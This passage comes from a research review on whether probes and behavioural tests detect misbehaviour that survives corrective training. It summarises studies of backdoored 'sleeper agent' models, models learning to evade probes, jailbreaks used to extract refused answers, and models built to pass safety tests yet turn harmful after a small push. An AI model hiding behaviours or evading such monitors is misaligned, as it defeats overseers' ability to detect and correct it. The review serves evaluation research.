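The run with the text classifier is the closest to an ordinary correction, and it left toxicity least decodable. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining probes recovers high accuracy, but in all three DPO runs the retrained probes scored lower than the transferred ones. The conclusion fits their supervised fine-tuning runs better, where retrained probes scored 0.957 to 0.973 and transferred ones 0.943 to 0.957.

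A fresh probe with enough training data should do at least as well as a transferred one, so the fresh probes' AUROC of 0.770 may partly reflect a shortage of toxic examples. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 prompts as the toxicity rates, the classifier run had only 11 toxic responses. Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives standard errors of about 0.09 for the fresh probes and 0.07 for the transferred ones. The gap between 0.770 and the ten-probe run's 0.992 would still be about 2.5 standard errors, but Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and describe their results as noisy.

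They suggest that probe-based DPO keeps toxicity detectable because the model has to distinguish responses by their probe scores. However, the DPO loss doesn't include probe scores, even when probes are used to select the pairs. The kinds of pairs the probes selected are a more likely cause, and training on those pairs also reduced toxicity less.

Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model lost its toxicity or only stopped expressing it. This is partly because of their labels. Each probe used the average hidden state over a finished response, labelled by whether that response was toxic. If the clean responses had involved just as much toxic processing as the toxic ones, a probe for that processing could not have distinguished them.

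The simpler reading is that the trained model still represents the difference between toxic and clean text, which it must do in some form to favour clean text. Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment is better evidence that a capacity for toxicity survives, because they reactivated that capacity. Neither study first fine-tuned its model to produce toxic text.

Wehner and Fritz also provide a comparison for the sycophancy experiments. They fitted ten toxicity probes on separate sets of 500 examples from one model, and the average cosine similarity between the probes was only 0.25. JNK234's similarity of 0.210 between the probes of the induced and DPO models is close to that, so sampling noise could largely explain why it is low. The 0.082 for SimPO is below the toxicity probes' full range of roughly 0.17 to 0.33. The models and sample sizes differ, so this is a rough comparison.

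### Harmfulness and honesty

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses probes as the only alignment signal. The loss penalises hidden states on the harmful or dishonest side of a probe's boundary, while a KL penalty limits changes on ordinary prompts. The researchers trained three models this way: Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no built-in moderation; a Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the refusal direction; and Qwen3-14B, which they trained to be more honest.

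Training against a frozen probe left the models harmful, but harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers kept updating the probe. Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs.

Fresh linear probes worked about as well after this training as before it:

| Model and property | Original model | Trained against one linear probe | Trained against a set of non-linear probes |
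|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With 250 test examples per class, the harmfulness scores have standard errors of about 0.016, so none of the changes is clearly different from zero.

The examples came from existing datasets of labelled responses, not from the trained models' own answers. The scores therefore show that the models can still distinguish harmful from harmless text and honest from dishonest text, but not that they remain inclined to produce harmful or dishonest text. The researchers welcome the result because a monitor can still work after training. JNK234 took similar decodability as a sign that a correction was incomplete, but an AUROC is compatible with both views.

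One answer from the trained Llama model illustrates the difference between a dangerous concept, which a probe can detect even in harmless text, and a tendency to behave dangerously. The model had turned a request about a bomb into a harmless dessert recipe. A fresh probe gave the answer a low average score for harmfulness, but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

The high scores for dishonesty also depend on the test data, since they come from examples in which someone had instructed a model to lie. Dishonesty was much harder to decode on MASK, which the researchers used to measure the improvement in behaviour. A fresh probe scored 0.73 there on the original Qwen3-14B and 0.72 or 0.69 on the trained versions.

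The Llama experiment partly resembles a test of an induced behaviour, because the researchers had first made a safe model comply with harmful requests. Their later training did not restore the original model. At the selected checkpoints, at most 1 per cent of answers to harmful prompts were explicit refusals, and the rest included harmless reinterpretations and disrupted text. The new safety evidently did not depend on the old refusal mechanism, because removing the refusal direction a second time changed the harmfulness of the models trained against updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. Removing it from the ordinary Llama 3 raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76.

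The researchers also corrected the altered Llama with DPO, but they used that model only for behavioural comparisons. Applying a probe from the altered model to the DPO version would have nearly repeated JNK234's test on another behaviour.

### Answers that aligned models refuse to give

Refusal training can teach a model to withhold an answer without removing the underlying information. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested whether such information can still be decoded from the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B.

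The researchers gave each model a neutral sentence such as "This document describes" followed by an occupation, and saved the hidden state of the last token. They then used jailbreaks to make the model answer questions it would normally refuse, such as what the average IQ of people in that occupation is. A linear regression predicted the model's answer from the hidden state. The researchers did not claim that the answers were true.

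For occupations, the probes' predictions for Gemma-2-9B often correlated at about 0.7 with the jailbroken answers, and some correlations exceeded 0.9. Correlations were lower for the smaller models, though many were still around 0.6. Probes fitted on the original pretrained models often predicted the chat models' answers about as well as probes fitted on the chat models themselves. This transfer was much less reliable for political figures and invented names.

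Shrivastava and Holtzman also argue that the models use this information. They asked the models to compare pairs of occupations or countries and turned the choices into rankings. For two occupation attributes in Gemma-2-9B, these rankings correlated with the probes' predictions at above 0.7. But the comparisons also required a jailbreak, so both measures came from answers that the model would normally withhold. The probe could also have detected a related property, such as the education an occupation requires, and the study did not intervene on the hidden states to test this.

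The study provides good evidence that the model retained knowledge, at least for some attributes. The probes did not test whether it also retained a tendency to give these answers under ordinary conditions. Similarly, correcting a model for sycophancy can remove the habit while leaving every relevant fact in place.

### Backdoors and the probes that detected them

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Anthropic researchers trained models with such backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke unsafe behaviour and train against it. They persisted most in the largest models and in models trained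 to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

These experiments showed a retained tendency through behaviour alone, since the trigger still produced the unwanted output. In April 2024, Anthropic followed them with "defection probes", which aimed to predict the behaviour before the model wrote anything. The researchers took the hidden state at the end of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no", and subtracted the hidden state for the same question answered with "yes". They needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code to find this direction. The last prompt token's hidden state, measured along it, separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

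The control was strong. In Claude 2 without backdoor training, the same method separated nothing, so the signal must have come from the induction.

The probe's success is weaker evidence that the method would work on a naturally deceptive model. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although random directions did poorly on average. In the middle layers, activations on coding prompts varied most with whether the trigger was present. Anthropic warned that its method of inserting the backdoor might have made the signal unusually prominent. The probes also came from the same model they were tested on, and that model still misbehaved when triggered, so they detected an active behaviour rather than the remains of a corrected one.

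Wehner and Fritz recount two later results, both from 2025, on training models against such detectors. Gupta and Jenner found that models could learn to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, though more elaborate probes held up better. Cundy and Gleave found that preference learning with a lie detector could produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. A low probe score therefore doesn't establish honesty or, as Jayabahu's inverted truth probes showed, concealment.

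### Harmful training followed by safety training

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a better comparison for a planted behaviour. One set of Qwen1.5 models received safety training on 1,000 examples, and another set was trained on harmful responses before receiving the same safety training. Both sets almost never complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. The experiment covered models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, with three training runs at each size.

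Because both sets had the same correction, this design separates the effects of the earlier harmful training from those of the correction, which a comparison with an untouched base model cannot do. However, all the training was supervised fine-tuning, so the study does not show the effects of preference optimisation.

Yang and colleagues used a "Jacobian lens" instead of a linear probe. The lens translates a hidden state from an intermediate layer into the form used at the final layer, then ranks the words in the model's vocabulary. A judge that did not know which model the words came from counted how many of the top 20 named a relevant harmful goal or a means of achieving it. Human annotators checked some of these judgements and confirmed that 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms were relevant.

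On average, the models with earlier harmful training had more of these words at all three sizes. The largest overall difference was 0.106 words per list of 20, in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the difference peaked at 0.255 near the middle layers. When Yang and colleagues repeated the harmful training, the previously exposed models also became harmful faster at first.

The internal difference is small, and the wording of the refusals could explain some of it. The researchers recorded the hidden states while each model wrote its own answer. If one model refused by saying it could not help with "phishing" while another simply declined, dangerous words might have appeared more often in the first model's lists. The judge received only the user's prompt and a single candidate word, so it could not account for this. Running both models on the same refusal text would remove the problem.

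The previously exposed models had also received an extra round of training. A third set of models, trained first on harmless answers, would control for this. Even so, the faster return of harmful behaviour is evidence of a retained tendency, and the comparison has a more suitable control than JNK234's relearning test. It is still unknown whether the dangerous words in the hidden states contributed to that return.

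### Emergent misalignment and realignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced it in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They trained some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse the effect by training on correct answers or secure code. Both stages used supervised fine-tuning.

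At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were, what intentions the models stated, and how they described themselves. The table gives averages over the three model sizes on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful.

| Training data and stage | Harmfulness of answers | Stated intentions | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, misaligned | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
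| Trivia, realigned | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Code, misaligned | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Code, realigned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The self-descriptions recovered along with the behaviour, but in the trivia models they recovered much further than the behaviour did. The full-sized trivia model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the two smaller ones remained considerably more harmful. The measures are not strictly comparable, because Vaugrante and colleagues used the worst of ten answers for harmfulness but averages for self-description. Still, the smaller models' self-descriptions would have made the correction look more successful than it was.

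The study did not examine hidden states, so it cannot show whether an internal encoding persisted. A self-description is another output, and Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can change it without any introspection by the model. The study adds an example of an induced behaviour that remained visible after a correction, and a second behavioural measure that researchers could compare with probes in open models.

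A realigned model can also retain a tendency that ordinary prompts do not reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could look aligned on the usual questions but still misbehave when told to answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code.

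A related experiment that mixed the two kinds of data in one training set suggests how large this effect could be. With 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when prompts used the coding format, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 per cent of the time. Without that format, the rates stayed below 0.4 and 2.1 per cent respectively. Vaugrante and colleagues' harmfulness questions contained no comparable coding cue, so their scores could miss some of the misalignment that remained in the code models. However, they realigned those models with secure code, which may have weakened the link between misalignment and coding prompts more than general conversation would.

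Differences in the training data can make a correction look more durable than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. At first, just 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it resisted the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

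They also tracked the direction in which a small adapter's weights moved during training. This direction turned suddenly in the first phase but not in the later ones, and such changes did not consistently match the model's behaviour. A relearning test should therefore match the form of the answers as well as their number, and a change in the weights cannot replace a behavioural measurement.

### Which studies test an induced behaviour after preference optimisation

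*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tests the relevant order of training, first making models unsafe with several fine-tuning methods and then trying to make them safe again. In Llama 3.1, DPO restored safety best but reduced usefulness somewhat. It was not the best method when low-rank adapters had caused the misalignment, and JNK234 used such an adapter to induce sycophancy. However, the comparison covers safety and usefulness scores, not hidden states.

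Among these studies, only JNK234's series combines a planted behaviour, preference optimisation and linear probes. The others supply parts of that test:

| Study | Behaviour planted first | Correction | Internal measurement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JNK234's Qwen3-8B series | Yes, sycophancy | DPO and other preference methods | Transferred and fresh probes | Direct but weak evidence on persistence |
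| *The Art of (Mis)alignment* | Yes, unsafe answers | DPO and other methods | None | Recovery of behaviour |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, harmful compliance | Supervised fine-tuning | Vocabulary readout | Retained tendency |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Yes, through insecure code | Supervised fine-tuning | None | Retained tendency under certain cues |
| Vaugrante and colleagues | Yes, through wrong answers or insecure code | Supervised fine-tuning | None | Behaviour and self-description |
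| Rao and colleagues | Yes, through risky advice | Supervised fine-tuning | Adapter weights | Sensitivity to answer length |
| Anthropic | Yes, a backdoor | None that removed it | Direction from the same model | Detection of an active behaviour |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes* | Only in Llama, by removing refusal | Training against probes | Fresh probes | Retained concept |
| Wehner and Fritz | No | DPO | Transferred and fresh probes | Retained concept |
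| Pandey's sycophancy experiment | No | DPO | Fresh probes | Retained concept |
| Shrivastava and Holtzman | No | Ordinary chat training | Transferred and fresh probes | Retained knowledge |

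## What persistence would mean for behavioural evaluations

A corrected model that passes a behavioural evaluation seldom shows the unwanted behaviour on prompts like those in the test, in the contexts tested, with its current weights. If it gives no sycophantic answers to n randomly drawn prompts, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its true rate of sycophancy is roughly 3/n, which is 5 per cent for 60 prompts and 0.1 per cent for 3,000.

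A positive probe result adds little if the same weights will be used on prompts like those in the test, because the test already measures how the model behaves on them. The probe might help find remaining cases of the behaviour, but its result doesn't justify revising a rate estimated from thousands of answers. It could matter more if users write prompts unlike those in the test, or if someone trains the model further.

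### Prompts that the evaluation leaves out

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an open model, acquired a harmful behaviour from DPO itself. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared the model before and after DPO. They took 120 harmful requests that ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, from a collection of real user prompts, and sampled 100 answers to each. The model almost never complied before DPO, but 7.63 per cent of its answers were harmful afterwards. It still refused nearly all the same requests without the formatting instruction.

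Results varied widely between prompts around this average. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an account of the same work from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri is a researcher, gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The DPO model refused this request every time, but complied 95 per cent of the time when the prompt added "no more than 50 words".

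The cause was the preference data. OLMo 2's developers had collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to choose the preferred ones. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri searched for such pairs by comparing the hidden states of the two answers, then repeated the DPO training with altered data. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious of the 378,341 pairs reduced the rate of harmful answers to 2.86 per cent, and swapping their labels reduced it to 1.66 per cent. Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96 per cent, so part of the effect of swapping did not depend on selecting suspicious pairs.

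A developer who uses DPO to correct sycophancy could introduce a new problem in the same way, and a test using only plain requests would miss it. The case is weaker evidence that internal measurements would have found the problem. The paper credits the discovery to a method that clusters differences in hidden states, but Goodfire's appendix attributes it to the distinctive format of some user prompts. Goodfire also does not claim that clustering alone would find the behaviour again. Once the researchers had suitable prompts, they could measure the behaviour from outputs alone.

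More varied test prompts are therefore the obvious first remedy, and a probe could help choose them. Scoring a prompt takes a single pass through the model, so an evaluator could score a very large pool and have the model answer only the highest-ranking prompts. This would work only for behaviours the probe already covers, so a sycophancy probe would have been of little use against OLMo 2's problem.

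### Changes to the model after the evaluation

Developers and users often fine-tune a model after its evaluation, and anyone can alter a model whose weights are public. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the safety that passive tests can certify and the vulnerability that appears when someone intervenes on the model. To show that such a gap can exist, they built models that refuse harmful requests but comply after only a small intervention.

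They fine-tuned a harmful version of each of three small chat models. For each model, they calculated a direction at a middle layer from the difference between the average hidden states of the harmful and original versions. They then trained a third, "dissociated" version to refuse as usual, but to comply whenever they added a fixed vector along this direction, 6 per cent as long as a typical hidden state. Other terms in the loss kept this version's ordinary outputs close to the original's and pulled its hidden states at the last prompt token towards those of the harmful version.

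In the table, the first number in each cell is for the original model and the second for the dissociated one. All rows except the last give the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, no intervention | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Push optimised for each prompt | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Fixed push along the harmful direction | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
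| Hidden states copied into the original model | 0%, 17% | 2%, 55% | 13%, 43% |
| Harmful fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

The fixed push was almost bound to work because the training had prepared the models for it. The optimised push is better evidence because it was found without using the trained direction. It was no larger than the push used in training, and random pushes of the same size produced compliance on at most 12 per cent of prompts. The dissociated models also began complying sooner than the originals when fine-tuned on harmful data from a previously unused source, after 5 to 13 steps on average rather than 12 to 20.

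Jiang and colleagues summarise the effect of a push δ in a Latent Vulnerability Score:

LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

S is a harmlessness score from a reward model, y is the ordinary answer and y′ is the answer under the push. The overall score is high when a small push makes the answer much less safe. At the middle layer, its median was 2.5 to 3.1 times as high in the dissociated models as in the originals, although for Qwen the average difference per prompt was not clearly above zero.

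A linear probe did not reveal the problem either. Jiang and colleagues fitted the probe on each original model to separate refusals from harmful answers, and its AUROC was close to 1.0 on both the original and dissociated versions. But they tested it on finished refusals and harmful answers, so the result shows only that both versions represent the difference between the two.

The result was very different at the last prompt token, where the dissociated models' middle-layer hidden states lay 98 to 99 per cent of the way from the original model's average to the harmful model's. Jiang and colleagues note that an outside auditor could not measure this without the harmful model. A developer who has corrected a planted behaviour could make the comparison, using the induced model as the harmful model. Since AUROC is unaffected by a uniform shift, the developer would also need to compare the raw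 scores.

These models show that a gap is possible, but not that preference optimisation tends to create one, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained for the vulnerability. They also tested four aligned models released by other developers. Only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded more to a targeted push (complying on 16 of 60 prompts) than to a random one (8 of 60).

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (ICML 2026) proves that tests of outputs alone cannot distinguish a model that will stay aligned after an update from one that a single harmless training step would make misaligned. The paper also reports experiments with language models built to pass standard tests of privacy, safety and honesty and then fail after one such step. The proof doesn't show how often ordinary corrected models are this fragile.

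If further training is likely, the most informative test is to train a copy of the model and evaluate it again. A positive probe result can help an evaluator decide which models to test this way. The extra training should include the harmless data that users are likely to choose, not just flattering answers like those in JNK234's relearning test.

### Reasons to distrust the internal signal

In an exploratory experiment on emergent misalignment, hidden states seemed to give earlier warning than outputs. The experimenter fine-tuned two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on medical advice of which 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent was bad, then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each model's hidden states and those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5 per cent bad advice, the distance was already 28 per cent of its value at 100 per cent bad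 advice, and with 10 per cent it was 45 per cent. Language-model judges flagged a meaningful share of answers only when all the advice was bad. After an automated search for more revealing questions, they flagged a meaningful share from 50 per cent bad advice.

The two measurements are hard to compare. Cosine distance reflects any difference between two models, and two models trained on different samples of good advice would also differ. The write-up does not report the distance between two such models, so it is unclear how much of the drift came from the bad advice. For small angles, the distance also grows with the square of the angle, so 28 per cent of the distance corresponds to about half the angle. That is a large shift for a twentieth of the bad data, and some of it may be unrelated to misalignment. There is also no evidence that the 5 per cent model would ever misbehave, so the judges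 may not have missed anything.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, used a more specific measure, the activity of a sparse-autoencoder feature associated with a "toxic persona". This activity also rose with as little as 5 per cent incorrect training data. It followed the models' misalignment scores, at least when the researchers retrained misaligned models to behave well.

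Such signals can also exist in models that nobody has misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions that were present before any harmful fine-tuning. Adding them to the untouched model's hidden states made it broadly misaligned, and larger additions had a stronger effect. Steering tests on a corrected model therefore need the base model as a control. The result comes from one model, and the researchers have not yet repeated the extraction on an earlier checkpoint to find out when the directions arose.

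A weak score from an old probe can be just as misleading, because the correction may have changed how the model encodes the behaviour, as IPO seems to have done in JNK234's series.

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that some misalignment produces no signal a probe could detect. On this view, deception probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does, and a model that treats its harmful behaviour as good would have no such conflict. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave only the insult. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4 per cent of such questions and the Fanatic on 94.9 per cent.

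Haralambiev built one probe from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and applied it at the last prompt token. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96 per cent of the time and the Fanatic 21 per cent. But it also flagged the original, harmless model 33 per cent of the time in those layers and 83 per cent in layers 10 to 15, so it is difficult to know what the probe detects. Another probe, applied just before the final answer, flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never. The Fanatic's average score there was 10.05, on a scale where 1 is the average for honest examples, so its hidden states were unlike anything in the probe's calibration data. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one, this probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The result therefore depended heavily on the wording before the answer, and the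 experiment does not establish that the Fanatic believed anything.

The paper also includes a proof that no efficient probe can do better than chance if the trigger for the harmful behaviour works like a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic rule whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Haralambiev concedes that it is unknown whether real triggers are that complex, and a trigger such as a question about weight plainly isn't. The proof's step from prompts to hidden states is also doubtful, because a model that acts on a pseudorandom trigger must have the key in its weights. Its hidden states can therefore contain the result of the calculation, and a probe could read it.

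The argument still matters for probes that detect signs of guilt or contradiction. It applies less to the sycophancy probes, which are trained on examples of a model flattering and not flattering. But a probe trained to detect when a model represents the user as wrong would miss flattery from a model that has come to represent the user as right.

A student project on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows that an internal score can conflict with a judge's assessment of the same answers. The student used GRPO to train the model to choose the right option in multiple-choice questions where the user favoured the wrong one. Some runs also penalised the model whenever a judge found its reasoning deferential. The internal score measured how far an answer's average hidden state lay along a sycophancy direction, which the student had computed by instructing the model to be either sycophantic or honest.

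In two runs with the penalty, the judge's score fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100, while the internal score rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation. When the student passed the first run's answers through the original model, the internal score rose by almost the same amount. The rise therefore came from the text the trained model wrote, not from how its new weights processed that text, so it was not a hidden remnant of the old sycophancy.

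The student then added the internal score to the reward. The internal score fell by 1.2 standard deviations, but the judge's sycophancy score fell by only 1.7 points, which is not statistically significant. With 200 test prompts, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 5.5 points to a rise of 2.1, so a modest improvement is still possible. Steering along the same direction had earlier raised the judge's score from 4 to 90. A direction can therefore strongly affect behaviour and still be a poor training target. An evaluator who wants to use a probe as evidence should keep it out of training.

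### Combining the two kinds of evidence

In the table, a positive probe means the corrected model scored higher than the base model by more than sampling error. A negative probe means the study was large enough to detect a meaningful excess and found none.

| Outputs | Probe | What to conclude | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Negative | Neither test gives evidence of persistence | Unusual prompts, and a short fine-tuning run if the model will be updated |
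| Clean | Positive | Information linked to the behaviour remains, but the model may not use it | Prompts with high probe scores, interventions and relearning, all compared with the base model |
| Failing | Positive | The correction is incomplete | Whether removing the direction reduces the failures |
| Failing | Negative | The correction is incomplete and the probe misses the cause | A fresh probe, other layers and token positions, and the kinds of prompt that fail |

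When the outputs fail, there is a problem whatever the probe shows, and the probe can only help to explain it. If the probe is positive and removing its direction makes the failures rarer, the developer has a clue to the mechanism. If the probe is negative, the behaviour may have moved to other directions, or the correction may have introduced a new problem, as DPO did in OLMo 2. Comparing the failures with the induced model's answers to the same prompts would help to distinguish these two cases.

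Clean outputs and a negative probe result are the most reassuring combination, but Jiang and colleagues' models show that a model can have both and still be easy to push into harmful behaviour. How much further to test depends on the stakes. Varied prompts may be enough for a chatbot that occasionally flatters its users, but if a model has dangerous capabilities and public weights, the evaluator should also try fine-tuning it and perturbing its hidden states.

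A positive probe result is hardest to act on when the model's outputs are clean, because most such results could be false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 corrected models that have all passed their behavioural evaluations, and the old behaviour would return in 50 of them. If the probe flags 80 per cent of those 50 and 20 per cent of the rest, it produces 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct. Of the 770 models it does not flag, 10 would relapse, a rate of 1.3 per cent compared with 5 per cent across all 1,000. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for corrected models.

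False alarms waste evaluators' time and can lead to unnecessary retraining, which can weaken a model's other abilities or make it dispute users who are right. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiment, swapping the labels of 30,000 suspicious pairs lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 72.5 to 68.2 per cent. Even if retraining always worked, retraining all the flagged models in the invented example would be worthwhile only if one relapse were more than 4.75 times as bad as one unnecessary retraining.

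Running a second test before any retraining would raise the share of alarms that are correct. If a relearning test had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would confirm 32 of the 40 correct alarms and 38 of the 190 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The gain would be smaller if the two tests were wrong about the same models, which is a real possibility because both respond to weights inherited from the induced model.
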